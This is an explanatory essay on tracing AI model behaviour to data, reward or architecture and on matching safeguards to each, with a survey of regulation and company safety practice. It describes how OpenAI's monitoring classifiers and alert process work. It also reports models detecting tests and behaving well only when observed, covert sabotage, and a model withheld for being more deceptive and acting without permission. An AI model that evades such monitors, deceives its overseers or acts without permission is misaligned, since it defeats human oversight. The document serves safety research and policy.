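Suppose 100 hospitals use AI systems, each with a 1% chance of having a certain flaw. On average, one hospital is affected, whether or not the systems share a model. If the flaws occur independently, the chance that all 100 hospitals have the flaw is 10⁻²⁰⁰. If all the systems use the same model, that chance is 1%, which creates a realistic risk that they all fail at once.

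Shared data can also produce shared weaknesses. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) finds that training systems on the same data appears to worsen outcome homogenization, in which the same people get bad results from every system. In Stevinson and colleagues' small networks, correlations in the inputs determined whether networks with different seeds had the same adversarial weaknesses. So a failure that many models share may still come from their data. To find out whether it depends on the data or the architecture, researchers would have to train the same architecture on unrelated data, and different architectures on the same data.

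The result would affect how a buyer such as a hospital should guard against the shared weakness. If the weakness comes from the data, the hospital can reduce its risk by adding a second system from a company with different data. If it comes from the architecture, the second system needs a different design. Researchers could study an architectural weakness in small public models and perhaps find a remedy that works for all of them, although attackers could study the same models.

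### Which safeguards suit which origins?

The table compares five kinds of safeguard by the origins of behaviour they can deal with.

| Safeguard | Origins it can cover | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering and documentation | Training data | Behaviour from the reward, architecture or algorithm, and traits hidden in unrelated data |
| Forecasts from smaller models | Any that the smaller models share | Behaviour that appears only in larger models |
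| Tests before release | Any | Behaviour that the tests don't trigger |
| Monitoring during training | Any | Behaviour that doesn't occur in training or that the monitor doesn't recognise |
| Inspection of internals | Any | Structures whose effect on behaviour nobody knows |

Filtering training data can work well when a dangerous ability requires specialised knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a filter that uses fixed rules and trained classifiers to find documents related to biological threats. Because pretraining datasets contain at least hundreds of millions of documents, even an accurate filter can miss many. For example, a filter that finds 99% of a million relevant documents would leave 10,000 in the dataset.

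*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) points out that unwanted passages often occur in otherwise harmless documents. Deleting whole documents therefore removes a lot of good text, which is a reason to filter individual tokens instead. The paper also mentions that early language models sometimes surprised researchers with knowledge that seemed absent from their training data. That knowledge may have come from such scattered passages. Failing to find an ability's source in the training data is therefore weak evidence that the ability did not come from that data.

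Filtering can also have side effects. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* cites findings that it can be harder to get a model to refuse requests correctly on a subject when the model has seen less undesired content about that subject.

Someone who has a model's weights can also restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports that filtering withstands this better than unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge after training. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) changed the training algorithm as well as the data. As a test case, they filtered medical knowledge out of the pretraining text and alternated ordinary training steps with steps that raised the loss on the unwanted material. To match an unfiltered model's medical predictions, their model with a billion weights needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text as a model trained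 with filtering alone.

*Beyond Data Filtering* discusses another approach, in which training makes unwanted knowledge collect in particular weights that developers can then remove. One such method reportedly worked even when developers had identified only half of the harmful examples, too few for filtering to succeed. In these cases, developers deliberately use training dynamics to create structure in the weights that makes a model safer.

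Documentation of the data helps researchers trace a behaviour to its source, but for a counterfactual test they also need the code, the rewards, the random seeds and preferably copies of the model from different stages of training.

Forecasts from smaller models should work best for behaviour that depends on an architecture or algorithm that stays the same as models grow. If the behaviour depends on the data or the reward, the smaller models also need similar data or rewards. Human forecasters have had mixed results. CSET describes forecasting competitions run by Steinhardt, in which researchers in 2021 greatly underestimated how well language models would do on certain tasks a year later, but made much more accurate forecasts for the following year.

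Testing a model before release doesn't require knowing where its behaviour comes from. But as CSET points out, tests can generally show that a model has an ability, not that it lacks one. If a model takes no harmful actions in 3,000 randomly chosen tests, its true rate of harmful actions could still be as high as about 0.1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a million similar uses a day would lead to about 1,000 harmful actions.

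The tests also have to resemble real use. If an agent has a one in 10,000 chance of doing something harmful at each step, a 50-step test has only a 0.5% chance of revealing it. In a 5,000-step task, the chance of at least one harmful action is 39%. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, during limited internal use, a model built for long tasks failed in new ways that existing tests had not captured. OpenAI concluded that tests should match the kind and length of real tasks.

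Monitoring can catch some of what tests miss, because it covers what a model does during training or use. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI uses classifiers that examine a model's internal activity at every token it produces. The classifiers pass possible problems to automated investigators, which look at the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The system adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running the models it monitors.

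The second stage matters because even rare mistakes add up. If a classifier examines a billion harmless tokens a day and wrongly flags one in a million, it produces 1,000 false alarms daily. A less sensitive classifier would produce fewer, but it would also miss more real problems.

Inspecting a network's internals could reveal a problem before it affects behaviour. Structure in the weights is particularly easy to measure, since calculating every neuron's connectivity requires no test inputs. Developers could record the width of the channels throughout training with little computation. At present they could not use these measurements to assess danger, because nobody has linked a channel to a harmful behaviour. Features that affect what a model does are more useful. For example, OpenAI researchers controlled GPT-4o's misbehaviour by strengthening and weakening one such feature.

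### What regulators and companies check now

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document how the models were trained and tested, and to publish a summary of the training content. If a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, its developer must also evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against attacks. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 sets out ways to meet these duties. The Act doesn't rely on checking training data alone, because the duties to evaluate models and reduce risks apply whether or not a dangerous behaviour comes from that data.

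In a document published in May, OpenAI (2026) explains how its practices align with the code. The process in its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that it has released and, in some cases, models it uses internally, where they might get around human oversight. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that company policies typically call for tests during training, before release and after release, and set conditions for halting development.

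In September 2026, OpenAI proposed stricter requirements for reinforcement learning in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It says developers should have structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before they continue any such training run for their most advanced models. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star", and says that "emergent complexity" at each new level of ability makes them hard to do as rigorously as in aviation or nuclear power. It seems to use "emergent" loosely here, to mean complications that come with greater ability rather than behaviour that does not come from the training data.

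Many of OpenAI's guidelines address particular sources of model behaviour. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that they call for checking training data by hand and with AI agents, and for penalising models that exploit flaws in their tests. Programs that score a model shouldn't be given its step-by-step reasoning. Otherwise, training might reward reasoning that looks harmless, and monitors would lose useful evidence.

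IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* describes another guideline that would make it easier to find out where developers have used a misaligned model's outputs, for example as training data or as scores for other models. This could help with subliminal learning, because developers could use a record of which model produced the data to identify data that carry the trait, even though a filter for harmful content would miss them.

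OpenAI also wants developers to track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and to set limits beyond which training can't continue. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written for governments by a group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. This makes tests less reliable, whether or not the behaviour they look for comes from the training data, because a model might behave well only when it recognises a test.

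By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that the company had introduced safety cases and was training its most advanced models without live internet access. Isolating a model limits the harm it can do, wherever its behaviour comes from. OpenAI says that during training it is less certain that a model will behave as intended, so it relies more on isolation and monitoring.

Outside organisations have also begun to examine where models' behaviour comes from. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post by the blogger thezvi, describes agreements that OpenAI signed with four of them in November. Each can see copies of models saved during training, source code and training data, depending on what it needs. Goodfire will examine the models' internals, and Apollo Research will assess whether training encouraged models to work covertly against their developers.

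Apollo's question is difficult because training can encourage a behaviour without rewarding it directly. In Anthropic's experiment, for instance, a check of the scores would have found no rewards for sabotage. Apollo will also examine whether demanding tests provoke such behaviour, whether it has occurred in internal use and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. These checks can reveal a problem even if nobody finds its origin.

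The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* notes that OpenAI's published case reports on the 2026 incidents involving AI agents don't show how common such behaviour is. We also can't separate the effects of the data, the reward and the architecture from case reports alone.

OpenAI dropped the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to go ahead without asking for permission. OpenAI hopes to apply further reinforcement learning to the same base model, which could provide better evidence about where the deception came from. If the deception disappears when only the reward changes, the original reward was a necessary part of the cause. If it persists under several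 very different rewards, the pretraining data or the architecture becomes a more likely explanation, and OpenAI would have to change one of those to find out which.
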